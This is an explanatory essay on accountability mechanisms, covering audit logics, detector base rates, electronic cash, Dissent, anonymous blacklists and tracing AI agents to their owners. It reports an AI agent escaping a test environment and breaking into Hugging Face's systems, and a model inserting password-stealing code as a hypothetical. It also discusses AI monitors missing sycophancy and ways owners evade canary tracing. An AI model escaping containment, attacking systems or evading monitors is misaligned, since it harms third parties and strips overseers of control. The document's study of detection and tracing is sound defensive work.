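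Failures to act are harder to define, because something that did not happen has no place in the sequence. The 2011 paper handles them by setting a limit, as in its example of a rule that if a principal does one thing, a second thing must be among that principal's next five events. Suppose a doctor who opens a record has to file a reason within five events, but instead sees a patient, orders a test, writes a prescription, sends a letter and makes a phone call. The phone call is the violation, although there is nothing wrong with making one, because the doctor could still have complied until then.

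Only the doctor's own events count towards the five. Otherwise a colleague could perform the fifth, and the definition would treat the colleague as the violator. Designers can also exclude events such as receiving a message, so that incoming messages do not use up the doctor's allowance.

A rule with no limit, such as "file a reason eventually", can never be violated in this sense, because the next event might always be the filing. The five-event rule also has a gap, because a doctor who does nothing after opening the record never reaches the fifth event. Most real deadlines are measured in time. American law, for example, requires a business that receives more than $10,000 in cash to report it to the tax authority within 15 days. The 2011 model records only the order of events, but Feigenbaum and colleagues say it could handle such rules. One way would be to add clock ticks to the trace,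 along with a rule that assigns each missed deadline to a person, since the model would otherwise count the clock as the violator.

### Deviations, security properties and standards

Accountability mechanisms look for three main kinds of violation:

| Target | Example | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from a protocol | A computer sends a message that its program would not have sent | The program, and everything the computer received and sent |
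| Breach of a stated security property | Someone opens a record that the property puts off limits | Evidence of the forbidden outcome |
| Breach of a standard that needs interpretation | A lender discriminates, or a copy goes beyond fair use | The facts, and someone entitled to interpret the standard |

PeerReview looks for deviations by replaying a machine's log on a reference program. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) points out that this requires a complete view of what each machine sent and received. In most security settings, participants see only the messages that reach them. One dishonest party can pass a secret to another without any judge noticing, or behave exactly as an honest party would. The paper cites an earlier result by Jagadeesan and colleagues that, to be sure of catching every deviation, an auditor would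 have to blame everyone capable of dishonesty.

Künnemann and colleagues therefore look for breaches of a stated security property, and hold accountable only the parties whose deviation caused the breach. In one example, a trusted monitor at a hospital carries out and logs any request that a doctor has signed. The property is that no exceptional request goes through, such as one for another doctor's patient. Suppose an attacker takes over three doctors' signing keys and uses two of them for exceptional requests. The log identifies those two doctors. The takeover of the third key leaves no trace, but it does not contribute to the breach. An auditor can ignore invisible deviations as long as nobody can break the property without leaving evidence.

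However, the auditor finds only the kinds of harm that someone thought to write down. Künnemann and colleagues also analysed a protocol that lets taxpayers check whether an authority calculated their results correctly. The authority can stall forever without violating the property, because it never produces an incorrect result. They leave open whether a protocol can hold a party accountable for finishing on time.

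A property can also be too broad. The hospital's property forbids every exceptional request, so a doctor treating another doctor's patient for a heart attack breaches it as well. The property is easy to check because checking it does not require determining whether the emergency was real.

That question calls for a standard, as do Kroll's other examples, such as whether consent was informed, whether copying was fair use and whether a decision was discriminatory. Software can calculate a lender's approval rate for each group of applicants, but someone has to decide whether the reasons for a difference are acceptable. Replacing the standard with a checklist does not solve the problem. Kroll notes that many organisations have suffered data breaches despite being certified as following best practice.

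Software can still check parts of a policy that includes subjective concepts. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) expresses in formal logic all the clauses on transmitting information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, an American health law. It represents subjective concepts as predicates that the software does not try to interpret. The algorithm checks as much of the policy as the current log allows and outputs a "residual policy" containing the parts it could not check. For example, if a rule allowed a hospital to send a record only when the sender believed it necessary, the software could confirm who sent what to whom and leave the question of belief to a person.

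### Checking conditions and obligations against a log

Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, in *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, put the burden of proof on the person under audit. Their system always grants access to data, and an auditor may later ask for a justification. A rule can contain conditions, which are facts that must hold, and obligations, which are actions that someone must perform. One of their examples is a rule that people aged 21 or over may drink alcohol if they pay $10. In slightly simplified notation:

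!paid(x, $10) → (age21(x) ∧ alcoholic(y) → drink(x, y))

The arrows mean "if … then" and ∧ means "and". The exclamation mark means that x has to pay for every drink, while a question mark would let one payment cover any number of drinks. Suppose Alice pays and then drinks a beer. Her log has two entries:

| Action | Conditions certified at the time | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice paid $10 | None | None |
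| Alice drank a beer | Alice is at least 21; beer is alcoholic | The payment above |

The audit of the beer has four steps:

1. The auditor looks up which permission the action required. Drinking a beer requires permission to drink it, while paying requires none.
2. Alice supplies a proof that she had the permission, using only the rules and the conditions and obligations logged with the action.
3. The auditor's software checks each step of the proof.
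4. The auditor checks that Alice has met and logged every obligation whose deadline has passed.

If Alice drinks a second beer on the same payment, she cannot justify it, because she can use each payment in the log only once. If the rule gives her a day to pay and she has not paid, she passes an audit an hour after the beer but fails an audit two days after it. Much as in the 2011 definition, a failure to act becomes a violation only when the time for acting has run out.

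Alice can choose not to log an action, but this usually works against her. If the auditor hears about the beer from someone else, the auditor treats it as an entry with no conditions and no obligations, so she has nothing to build a proof from. Cederquist and colleagues describe a permission that lasts from 4 to 4:30 one afternoon. Someone who used it without logging the action could not show afterwards that they had acted within that time. An agent who checks for a valid proof before acting, meets the obligations and logs everything relevant will pass any audit.

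Alice can also rely on someone else's permission. If Bob told her that she could print a document, she can cite his statement, and the auditor can then ask Bob to prove that he was entitled to make it.

The method works only if a trustworthy source can confirm that the conditions are met, for example by checking Alice's driving licence. In the break-glass case, nobody can confirm at the moment of access that the emergency is real.

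### Rules made after the event

All these methods need a rule to start from, but Kroll objected to the 2012 classification on the grounds that accountability can exist without one. The argument draws on how law works. Legislators often leave wording vague on purpose, because they cannot agree or because regulators and courts can better settle the details. A judge reviewing a case also knows more about what happened than anyone could have known beforehand. People who disagree about what fairness requires may still agree on who should decide disputes, and those decisions gradually establish a rule.

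The natural reply is that nobody can follow a rule that does not exist yet. Suppose a doctor opened a record last month for a suspected fracture, and auditors now decide that a suspected fracture is not an emergency and punish the doctor. The doctor had no notice of the rule, so the penalty could not have deterred the access.

The formal definition has the same problem. If V becomes true only when the auditors make their decision, the decision is the violation and the auditors are the violators. To avoid this absurd result, we have to assume that the rule already applied when the doctor acted and that the auditors only worked out what it was. Kroll similarly concedes that when engineers leave the details of a rule to a trained AI system, it is difficult to disclose the rule or assess whether it is acceptable.

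The reply is a good argument against punishing the first doctor, but a weaker one against holding the doctor accountable in Kroll's sense, which mainly means having to answer for one's actions. The auditors could ask the doctor to explain the access, decide that fractures do not count as emergencies, publish the decision so that everyone else has notice, and punish only later cases. Many cases need no precedent, since any doctor knows that curiosity about an ex-spouse is not an emergency. Making rules case by case is therefore reasonable where most cases are clear and the auditors publish their reasons. If the auditors keep their decisions secret or contradict themselves, the objection about notice applies to every case.

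Software can help turn past practice into rules. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* describes a program that infers policies from a log for a person to validate. It looks for the most restrictive policy that the log satisfies. An organisation can then use the validated policies to prevent violations, and has fewer log entries to audit. The researchers tested the program on simulated healthcare logs. In a real hospital where staff often looked up their neighbours' records, the program might infer that this was allowed, and only the human check would stop it from becoming a rule.

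Written rules also need revision as decisions accumulate. Public bodies in Denmark use software that represents laws as graphs to guide their staff through cases. Thomas Hildebrandt, who helped develop the method, said in a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar that Könighofer and colleagues reported on that law must still be open to reinterpretation.

### Rules for AI users, models and developers

AI companies publish rules for their users, their models and themselves. A usage policy binds users, for example by forbidding them to create malicious software. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the model should act. A safety commitment binds the company, for example to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release. Some laws also define incidents that companies must report.

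The user, the model, or both can break their rules in a single conversation. If the user asks for malicious software and the model writes it, both have broken their rules. If the model refuses, only the user has broken a rule. If the user asks for a program to back up files and the model adds code that steals passwords, the violation is the model's alone. A log of conversations can record all three cases, but it cannot show whether the developer tested the model before release.

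Whether a machine can check a clause depends largely on its wording, as some simplified examples show:

| Clause | Binds | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create malicious software | User | Partly: software can recognise much harmful code, but security researchers write similar code for legitimate reasons |
| Do not make a payment without approval | Model | Yes, if the log records both payments and approvals |
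| Do not flatter users | Model | Poorly: the checker needs to know what an honest answer would have been |
| Complete safety tests before release | Developer | Yes for the dates, but not for whether the tests were good enough |

The audit logic could handle the payment clause almost as written. A company could make other clauses easier to check by rewriting them in the same way, but the rewritten clauses might not cover what the company cares about. For example, an agent that gets a confused customer's approval for a ruinous payment still complies with the payment clause.

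For clauses that need judgment, companies can use a second AI model as a monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, found that they detected breaches of safety rules and permissions most easily. They often missed bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When asked for evidence, the monitors missed fewer permission breaches but raised far more false alarms, perhaps because they read too much into any suspicious phrase they could quote. Across the models tested, those that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54).

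### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a company records one million interactions, of which 100 break its rules. Its detector flags 95% of violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless interactions (its specificity). It will flag 95 violations, but also 1% of the 999,900 harmless interactions, or 9,999. Only about one in 106 alarms will be correct.

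In general, if p is the share of interactions that are violations, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of alarms that are correct is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, since it would add only five correct alarms and leave the 9,999 false ones. Specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.99% for half the alarms to be correct.

The same detector works much better when violations are common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, uses an estimate that about 8% of the queries that users send to AI systems are malicious. At that rate, most alarms would be correct:

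| Per million interactions | 0.01% are violations | 8% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 80,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 76,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 89% |

*PreAct-Bench* uses the 8% figure as a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave, but acknowledges that the two rates differ. If models misbehave much less often than users misuse them, a detector good enough to enforce a usage policy could be nearly useless for enforcing a behaviour specification.

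Tools that look for made-up citations in academic papers already have this problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of such tools, estimates that if 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. Some models that caught at least 89% of false citations did even worse, because they flagged so many genuine ones. At rates of 1 to 2%, the best tool still raised four or five false alarms for each correct one.

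A detector like the company's can still be useful for choosing which interactions people should read. If a reviewer needs five minutes per interaction, checking all the alarms takes about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the whole log. A second detector with the same accuracy could reduce the alarms to about 190, of which roughly 90 would be correct, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably would not be, since the same harmless requests tend to trigger both. The company should not punish users based on the first alarm alone, because if it suspended an account for each one, about 99% of the suspensions would be mistakes.

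### Auditing rare errors

The calculation assumes the company knows how many violations there are. It could estimate the number by having people check a random sample, but a sample of 1,000 interactions has about a 90% chance of containing none of the 100 violations. Even a sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The company would need to check about 30,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates violation rates with AI labelling. It reports that daily estimates for rare violations are very uncertain, and its remedies include larger samples and combining a week's results.

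*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves related limits for a different problem, checking whether a model's confidence is justified. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. If an auditor has so few test cases with known answers that the expected number of model errors among them is well below one, no method can detect a calibration problem as large as the model's error rate. For a model that errs once in 10,000 cases, the auditor therefore needs roughly 10,000 such test cases to detect a problem of that size.

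Measuring the calibration error takes more cases. With randomly chosen cases, the best achievable margin of error is roughly proportional to (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of cases, and L limits how quickly the calibration error can change as the model's confidence changes. Halving the margin therefore takes eight times as many cases. More accurate models are harder to audit if the margin must shrink in proportion to the error rate, because a model with one-tenth the error rate needs 100 times as many cases.

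Auditors can do better by choosing which cases to check. The margin is then roughly proportional to √(ε/m), so errors that are ten times rarer require only ten times as many cases. Wang tested this with three models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. With 2,000 chosen questions per model, the calibration estimate was off by less than 0.01 for all three.

Wang also proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration without some known correct answers, even if the judge is a very capable AI model. This is a worst-case result. A capable judge may well know most of the answers, but the auditor can confirm that only by checking some of them independently.

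These theorems depend on assumptions about how smoothly calibration errors vary, and they do not directly cover policy violations. But the difficulty with rare events also applies to violations, and it is greatest for those a detector misses. In the company's log, the detector passes 989,906 interactions, five of which are violations. An auditor checking these at random would have to read almost 200,000 on average to find one. The company therefore cannot easily measure its detector's 95% sensitivity from the log. It can instead plant known violations and count how many the detector catches, but the result is reliable only if the planted violations resemble real ones.

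## What is learned about the violator

An auditor who has confirmed a violation may still not know who committed it, and sometimes the system's designers intended that. Some accountability mechanisms disclose nothing about violators, while others require every participant's name from the start:

| What someone learns | Example | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In some auctions, a dishonest bidder ends up worse off without anyone noticing the dishonesty | No one |
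| That a violation occurred | A log no longer matches the hash that an auditor saved | The auditor |
| A pseudonym | A forum account with an invented name posts abuse | The forum's moderators and readers |
| A real identity, but only after a violation | A customer spends the same electronic coin twice | The bank |
| A real identity, known throughout | A doctor gives a medical ID to open a record | The medical practice |

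A mechanism can also reveal different information to different people. Feigenbaum and colleagues give the example of police wiretaps, which must stay secret but also follow rules. Each officer could submit the details of their wiretaps in encrypted form. A technique called secure multiparty computation would then check the details against the rules and count the wiretaps without decrypting anything. The public would learn the number of wiretaps and whether the officers had complied, but no names or places.

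### Electronic cash

A digital coin is a string of numbers, so its owner can copy it and spend it twice. A shop can guard against this by calling the bank before each sale to ask whether anyone has already deposited the coin. *Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990; first presented in 1988) removed the need for this call by letting the shop accept the coin immediately and the bank find out later if someone cheated. Customers who spend each coin once stay anonymous, even to the bank that issued it.

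The bank issues coins with a blind signature, which lets it sign something it cannot see. In the simplest version, Alice picks a random number x and computes f(x), where f is a function that nobody knows how to reverse. She picks another random number r and sends the bank r³·f(x). The bank takes a dollar from her account and returns the cube root, r·f(x)^(1/3). All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large number n, and only the bank can calculate cube roots in this arithmetic, because only the bank knows n's prime factors. Alice divides by r to get f(x)^(1/3). Anyone can check that this is the bank's signature, but the bank cannot link it to her.

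To make cheating traceable, the coin also contains Alice's account number, split into two shares. Suppose the number is 1011. Alice picks the first share at random, say 0110. She then chooses a second share that differs from the first wherever her account number has a 1, which gives 1101. Anyone with both shares can recover the number by writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, an operation called XOR:

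```
0110
1101
----
1011
```

One share alone reveals nothing about the account number. If the bank has only 1101, every four-digit account number is still possible, because each would correspond to a different first share.

The coin contains many such pairs, each with a new random first share. When Alice pays, the shop picks one share from each pair at random, and she reveals it. The shop checks that these shares belong to the coin the bank signed, and later sends them to the bank. If Alice spends a copy of the coin elsewhere, the second shop makes its own random choices:

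| Pair | Alice's two shares | First shop sees | Second shop sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 and 1101 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 2 | 1001 and 0010 | 0010 | 1001 |
| 3 | 0101 and 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 4 | 1100 and 0111 | 1100 | 1100 |

The shops chose differently for the second pair, so the bank can combine 0010 and 1001 to get 1011. Alice escapes only if both shops make the same choice for every pair. With k pairs, the probability of this is 2⁻ᵏ, so the bank identifies her with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is about 94% with four pairs. With 20 pairs, her chance of escaping is about one in a million.

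Since the bank cannot see what it signs, Alice might try to put a false account number in the coin. To prevent this, the bank makes her prepare twice as many pairs as the coin needs. It picks half of them at random, makes her open them, and signs the rest only if the opened ones are correct. If the coin needs 20 pairs and she falsifies 20 of the 40, the chance that the bank opens only the honest ones is about one in 138 billion. Falsifying fewer doesn't help her, because each false pair at least halves her chance of passing the inspection, which cancels out the advantage of having one fewer pair that could expose her.

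Chaum and colleagues also addressed collusion between a customer and a shopkeeper. Alice could spend a coin at Bob's shop and tell a dishonest shopkeeper, Charlie, which shares she revealed. If Charlie then sends the bank the same shares as Bob, the bank knows that one of the shops is lying, but not which, and it cannot trace Alice. Their remedy is to give each shop a fixed pattern for choosing which shares to request, and to make each pattern differ from every other shop's in many places.

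The bank could also frame Alice, because it knows her account number and can invent a second set of shares. To prevent this, she adds random numbers to the identity in each pair and signs a scrambled version of them. The bank can then prove that she spent a coin twice only by producing more of these random numbers than it saw during the inspection. This protection works only if the bank cannot forge her signature. Her anonymity when she spends honestly is stronger, because it would hold even if the bank had unlimited computing power.

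*Detecting Double Spending*, Finney's explanation of the scheme for programmers, points out that the shop can accept the coin because the bank will honour it and sue Alice for the loss. As with Jane's card payment, the merchant gets paid without knowing who the customer is.

### Dissent

The bank can define double spending exactly. Disruption in an anonymous messaging group is also easy to define, but harder to trace. In *Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging*, Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford (2010) imagined journalists who share leaked documents without revealing, even to each other, who received them. In earlier anonymous messaging systems, one hostile member could garble everyone's messages without being identified.

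Their protocol, Dissent, lets the group trace the disruptor. It starts by shuffling one short message from each member:

1. Each member encrypts their message in two sets of layers, an inner and an outer one, with one layer in each set for every member.
2. The members pass the list of encrypted messages around. Each removes their own outer layer from every message and shuffles the list.
3. Once all the outer layers are off, each member checks that their own message, still in its inner layers, is on the list.
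4. If everyone finds their message, they all publish the keys to the inner layers, and everyone can read the messages.
5. If anyone's message is missing, the members destroy those keys and reveal how they encrypted the outer layers. This lets everyone retrace the shuffle and find who tampered with it, while the messages stay unreadable.

Long documents would make the shuffle slow, so the members shuffle only short descriptions of them. These descriptions assign each member a stream of random-looking bits to send, and the streams combine to produce the documents. The descriptions also include a hash of each stream. If a member sends the wrong bits, the person whose document was garbled can use another shuffle to anonymously accuse that member.

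After each run, either every honest member has every honest member's message, or all honest members have proof against at least one disruptor. Nobody has valid proof against an honest member. If there are several disruptors, a failed run may expose only one, but a group that expels everyone it exposes can't have more failed runs than disruptors.

Dissent traces only people who break the protocol. A journalist who follows the protocol while circulating a forged document remains anonymous, because the designers did not want a majority or an authority to unmask someone for an unpopular message. Anonymity also requires at least two honest members, since the others could identify a lone honest member's message as the only one they had not written.

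The group has to be closed, because expelling a disruptor is useless if they can rejoin under a new name. It also has to be fairly small. In tests, sending a one-megabyte message took less than a minute with four members, four minutes with 20, and 14 minutes with 40. According to *A Survey on Routing in Anonymous Communication Protocols* (2016), a later version supports larger groups using dedicated servers, at least one of which has to be honest.

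### Banning someone without identifying them

Many violations, such as vandalism on Wikipedia, are a matter of judgment, so no one can design a coin that reveals its owner's identity if an edit is inappropriate. A third party could be given the power to unmask anyone, but then every user has to trust it. In *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, Tsang, Au and colleagues (2007) found a way for a website to ban people without learning who they are.

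A user first enrols with a manager, who checks that they are eligible and gives them one credential. The credential contains a secret number x that even the manager does not know. Each time the user logs in, their computer picks a new random number s and leaves the website a ticket consisting of s and

t = H(s ‖ website)ˣ

where H is a hash function whose output is suitable for this arithmetic. Nobody can work out x from the ticket, or tell whether two tickets came from the same person. The website keeps the ticket with a record of what the user did. If a moderator later decides that an edit was vandalism, they add its ticket to a blacklist.

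At the next login, the user has to prove that their x did not produce any ticket on the list. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A banned user cannot produce this proof, and the website learns only that someone on the list tried to log in. That is less than it would learn from a pseudonym, which would connect the person's visits. The website can lift a ban by removing the ticket from the list.

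Because the ticket includes the website's name, other websites cannot use it. Tsang and colleagues describe a variant without the name, which would let Wikipedia ban people who misbehaved on YouTube. Wikipedia would also learn that anyone it refused because of a YouTube ticket had used YouTube.

The main drawback is the amount of calculation, which grows with the length of the list. On a 2007 desktop computer, logging in took 0.06 seconds with an empty list and about 4.5 seconds with 1,600 entries. Tsang and colleagues considered this workable for a site like Wikipedia, whose English pages received about two edits per second at the time. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) later made the website's checks much faster for long lists. According to *ShadowBlock* (2025), however, forgiving a user in SNARKBlock by removing an entry from the list forces all remaining users to redo their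 proofs.

### Does accountability threaten anonymity?

Accountability doesn't always require participants to have a lasting identity that others know, as electronic cash, Dissent and anonymous blacklists show. The auction also penalises dishonest bidders without identifying anyone. But some influential experimental systems do require every participant to have such an identity, and Feigenbaum and colleagues report that many cyber-rights advocates are suspicious of accountability because they expect it to end anonymity online.

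In their 2014 paper on open and closed systems, Feigenbaum and colleagues distinguish principals, the people who take part in a system, from "nyms," the identities they use in it. A system is more open or more closed depending on how strongly people must be bound to their nyms before they can take part.

A penalty on a nym hurts the principal only if the nym is worth something. An online seller with ten years of good reviews loses a lot when the marketplace closes the account, even if nobody knows the seller's real name, while a spammer who opened an account that morning loses almost nothing. The paper argues that a standard economic model, in which money simply adds to whatever else a person values, cannot capture the value of a reputation, and proposes a more general one.

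The advocates are right about systems in which someone can unmask any participant at will, and partly right about the three cryptographic systems, which all need some control over who joins. Alice has to identify herself to open a bank account, Dissent's members know who belongs to the group, and anonymous blacklists work only if each person gets a single credential. Tsang and colleagues do not try to stop people from obtaining several credentials under different identities. A system can therefore hold people accountable while letting them act anonymously, but usually only if they cannot return under a new identity.

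One argument for identifying violators by name is that a ban protects a website but does nothing for someone the violator has already harmed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) argues that a victim of fraud needs a defendant, so there has to be a reliable way to trace an act with legal consequences to a specific legal person.

### Whom to identify when an AI agent acts

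With an AI agent, "who did it?" can have at least four answers. Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent sends a customer abusive messages:

| What an investigator identifies | What they can do with the answer |
|---|---|
| The model | Ask its developer whether the same fault affects other people |
| The running instance | Stop it and examine its log |
| The deployer, here the shop | Complain, claim damages or have its account suspended |
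| The user who gave the instructions | Find out whether someone asked for the abuse |

Identifying the model alone is rarely enough, because thousands of businesses may use the same one. An investigator also needs to know which program was using it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a system that produces cryptographic proof of the operator's identity and the code the agent ran.

The problem becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that each handover can leave a gap in accountability, because agents pass on instructions and credentials without anyone recording who is responsible.

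Labeling agents in advance is one way to close such gaps. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running instance, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about it, which could include whom to contact if it malfunctions. The identifier would help the customer stop the abuse even without learning the name of anyone at the shop.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose that users give an AI agent a credential stating whom it acts for and what it may do. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with their account at another. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent could then check that the customer had authorised it to make payments. The credential would also help establish whether an agent had exceeded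 its authority.

Labels also make agents easier to track. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) suggests giving an agent a separate profile for each setting, such as finance or supply chains, and disclosing only the details each check requires. However, labels help only when they are present, and scammers have every reason to omit them.

### Tracing agents to their owners

In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack whom to contact, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a method for tracing agents that carry no label.

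Most capable agents run on models hosted by a company, which the paper calls the vendor. Victims see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor has each account's logs but does not know what the agent is doing in the outside world. The method connects the two with a planted signal, known as a canary:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal in something the agent will read.
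2. The investigator notes when the agent read it and sends the signal and the approximate time to one or more vendors.
3. Each vendor searches its logs from that period for the signal.
4. The vendor reviews the matching accounts, and can warn or suspend the owner or pass the information to the investigator.

If the owner isn't trying to hide, the signal can be as simple as an invented reference number. The researchers recovered every such number that reached the model. Some never reached it because agents often strip or summarise web pages first, so it is best to put the numbers in visible text.

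A scammer can remove odd codes or have another model rephrase everything before the agent sees it. For such cases, the investigator plants a random selection of ordinary properties. In a phone call, these might be the caller's mood, topic and way of speaking. Each is common, but the combination may be rare among conversations happening at that moment. Removing these properties also tends to remove information the agent needs.

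Chocron and colleagues tested this on computer-generated conversations, web pages and a hacking agent attempting 15 security challenges. They planted five properties each time and required three matches for conversations and four for the others:

| Setting | Traced, no evasion | Traced after rephrasing | Traced after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
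| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the owner knows every property the investigator might use, but not which ones they chose, and changes all the ones they find. This defeats the method in most conversations, a serious weakness because many scams are conversations. Planting nine properties raised the success rate after rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer would probably need.

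The owner could instead discard every input that contains too many of the possible properties. This stops the tracing, but at one setting the agent would have had to ignore 84% of ordinary conversations.

As with the detectors for rare violations, most matches would be wrong. Among 10,000 conversations in the relevant period, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches along with the correct one. A stricter setting reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a shortlist for people to review. The success rates may also be somewhat too high for web pages and hacking, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text.

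The method does not work on agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. It also requires vendors to keep logs and cooperate, and the investigator to expose the agent to the signal. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which someone may have stolen or opened under a false name.

The method also lacks an important protection of electronic cash, where the bank cannot identify Alice unless she spends a coin twice. Canaries do not mathematically require a violation, so an investigator could use them to trace a harmless agent, including one run by a political dissident. Chocron and colleagues would rely on vendors to prevent this by accepting requests only from authorised parties with a legitimate reason, limiting the number of requests, and keeping records of them for audit.

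### Official identity systems

A Chinese government system divides the power to unmask an agent's owner between two agencies. He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run parts of it, describe the design in a paper written before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026. It works as follows:

1. The owner proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry keeps the name and gives another agency, the State Information Center, only a reference number.
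2. The State Information Center links the reference number to the agent's cryptographic key and gives the agent a credential.
3. When a service asks for it, the agent proves that it has a verified owner. The service keeps the proof but does not learn the owner's name.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority obtains the reference number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry.

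As in electronic cash, neither half identifies anyone alone, but here an official order brings the halves together, rather than the violation itself. He and colleagues concede that no technical barrier stops a state from compelling both agencies improperly, but argue that doing so would at least leave a record at each. Without saying which case applies to China, they think such a system makes sense where people have more to fear from companies than from the state, and that nobody should use one where courts cannot restrain the authorities.

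The system also has practical gaps. Registration is voluntary, so a scammer can avoid services that require it. An owner can register an agent on behalf of someone else. Agents created by another agent may share its key, and a trace then cannot show which of them acted. The State Information Center does not know owners' names, but it can see which agents belong to the same person.

The four approaches disclose different things to different people:

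| Approach | What others see in normal use | Who can identify the owner | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers (Chan and colleagues) | An identifier and information about the instance | Whoever can link the identifier to the owner | The deployer's |
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | On whose behalf the agent acts, and what it may do | The service that checks the credential | The user's |
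| Canaries (Chocron and colleagues) | Nothing | The vendor, and possibly the investigator | The vendor's |
| Divided identity (He and colleagues) | That the agent has a verified owner | A legal authority that obtains both halves | The owner's and both agencies' |

Delegation suits a bank that has to know its customer. Of the four methods, only canaries could catch an owner who refuses to register or label an agent.

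China has also published seven national standards for connecting agents. Li (2026), in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, reports that they cover how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use outside tools. Sina's *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) describes them as guidance.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments by April, and the paper drew more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk. The announcement still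 described the project as planned.

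## How evidence becomes a finding of blame

In the film *Flight*, an airline pilot drinks and takes cocaine before take-off, and the plane goes into a dive. The pilot has broken the rules, but the plane dives because the maintenance crew had not replaced a part when it was due. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Programs as Actual Causes*, use the story to separate breaking a rule from causing harm. A pilot might lose a licence for flying drunk, while someone who caused a fatal crash might go to prison for manslaughter.

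An investigator who has traced an AI agent to its owner, or a login to a doctor, must also distinguish proof that the person broke a rule from proof that they caused the harm. If a newspaper prints a patient's diagnosis, a log may prove that a doctor opened the record when there was no emergency, but not that the doctor gave the diagnosis to the newspaper.

### Fair and complete verdicts

*Accountability* (2010), by Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt, sets two requirements for a judge, the person or program that examines the evidence. Fairness means that the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol. Completeness means that whenever the protocol fails to achieve its goal, the judge blames someone who misbehaved. A judge could easily achieve fairness alone by never blaming anyone, or completeness alone by blaming everyone after every failure.

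A verdict can also name a group. When Bob's and Charlie's shops deposit identical shares of the same electronic coin, the verdict "Bob or Charlie" is fair because it accuses neither individually. But the bank can hardly fine anyone based on it. Küsters and colleagues therefore let designers specify how precise the verdict must be for each kind of failure.

Künnemann and colleagues object that such statements break down when several parties misbehave together. The designer then either misses some culprits, blames people unfairly, or ends up writing the whole accountability mechanism into the requirement. They propose to look for causes instead. A group of parties S caused a violation if three conditions hold:

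1. The violation happened, and the members of S deviated from the protocol.
2. The violation would still have happened if everyone outside S had followed the protocol.
3. No smaller group within S meets the first two conditions.

For example, suppose A, B and C each hold a piece of a secret, and any two pieces reveal it. If A and B combine theirs, neither is a cause alone, because A's piece would have revealed nothing if B had behaved. The verdict is the pair {A, B}. If A also conspires with C to expose a different secret, the verdict lists two pairs, {A, B} and {A, C}, to distinguish the two conspiracies. A protocol provides accountability if the judge always produces exactly the right list, which is empty when nothing went wrong.

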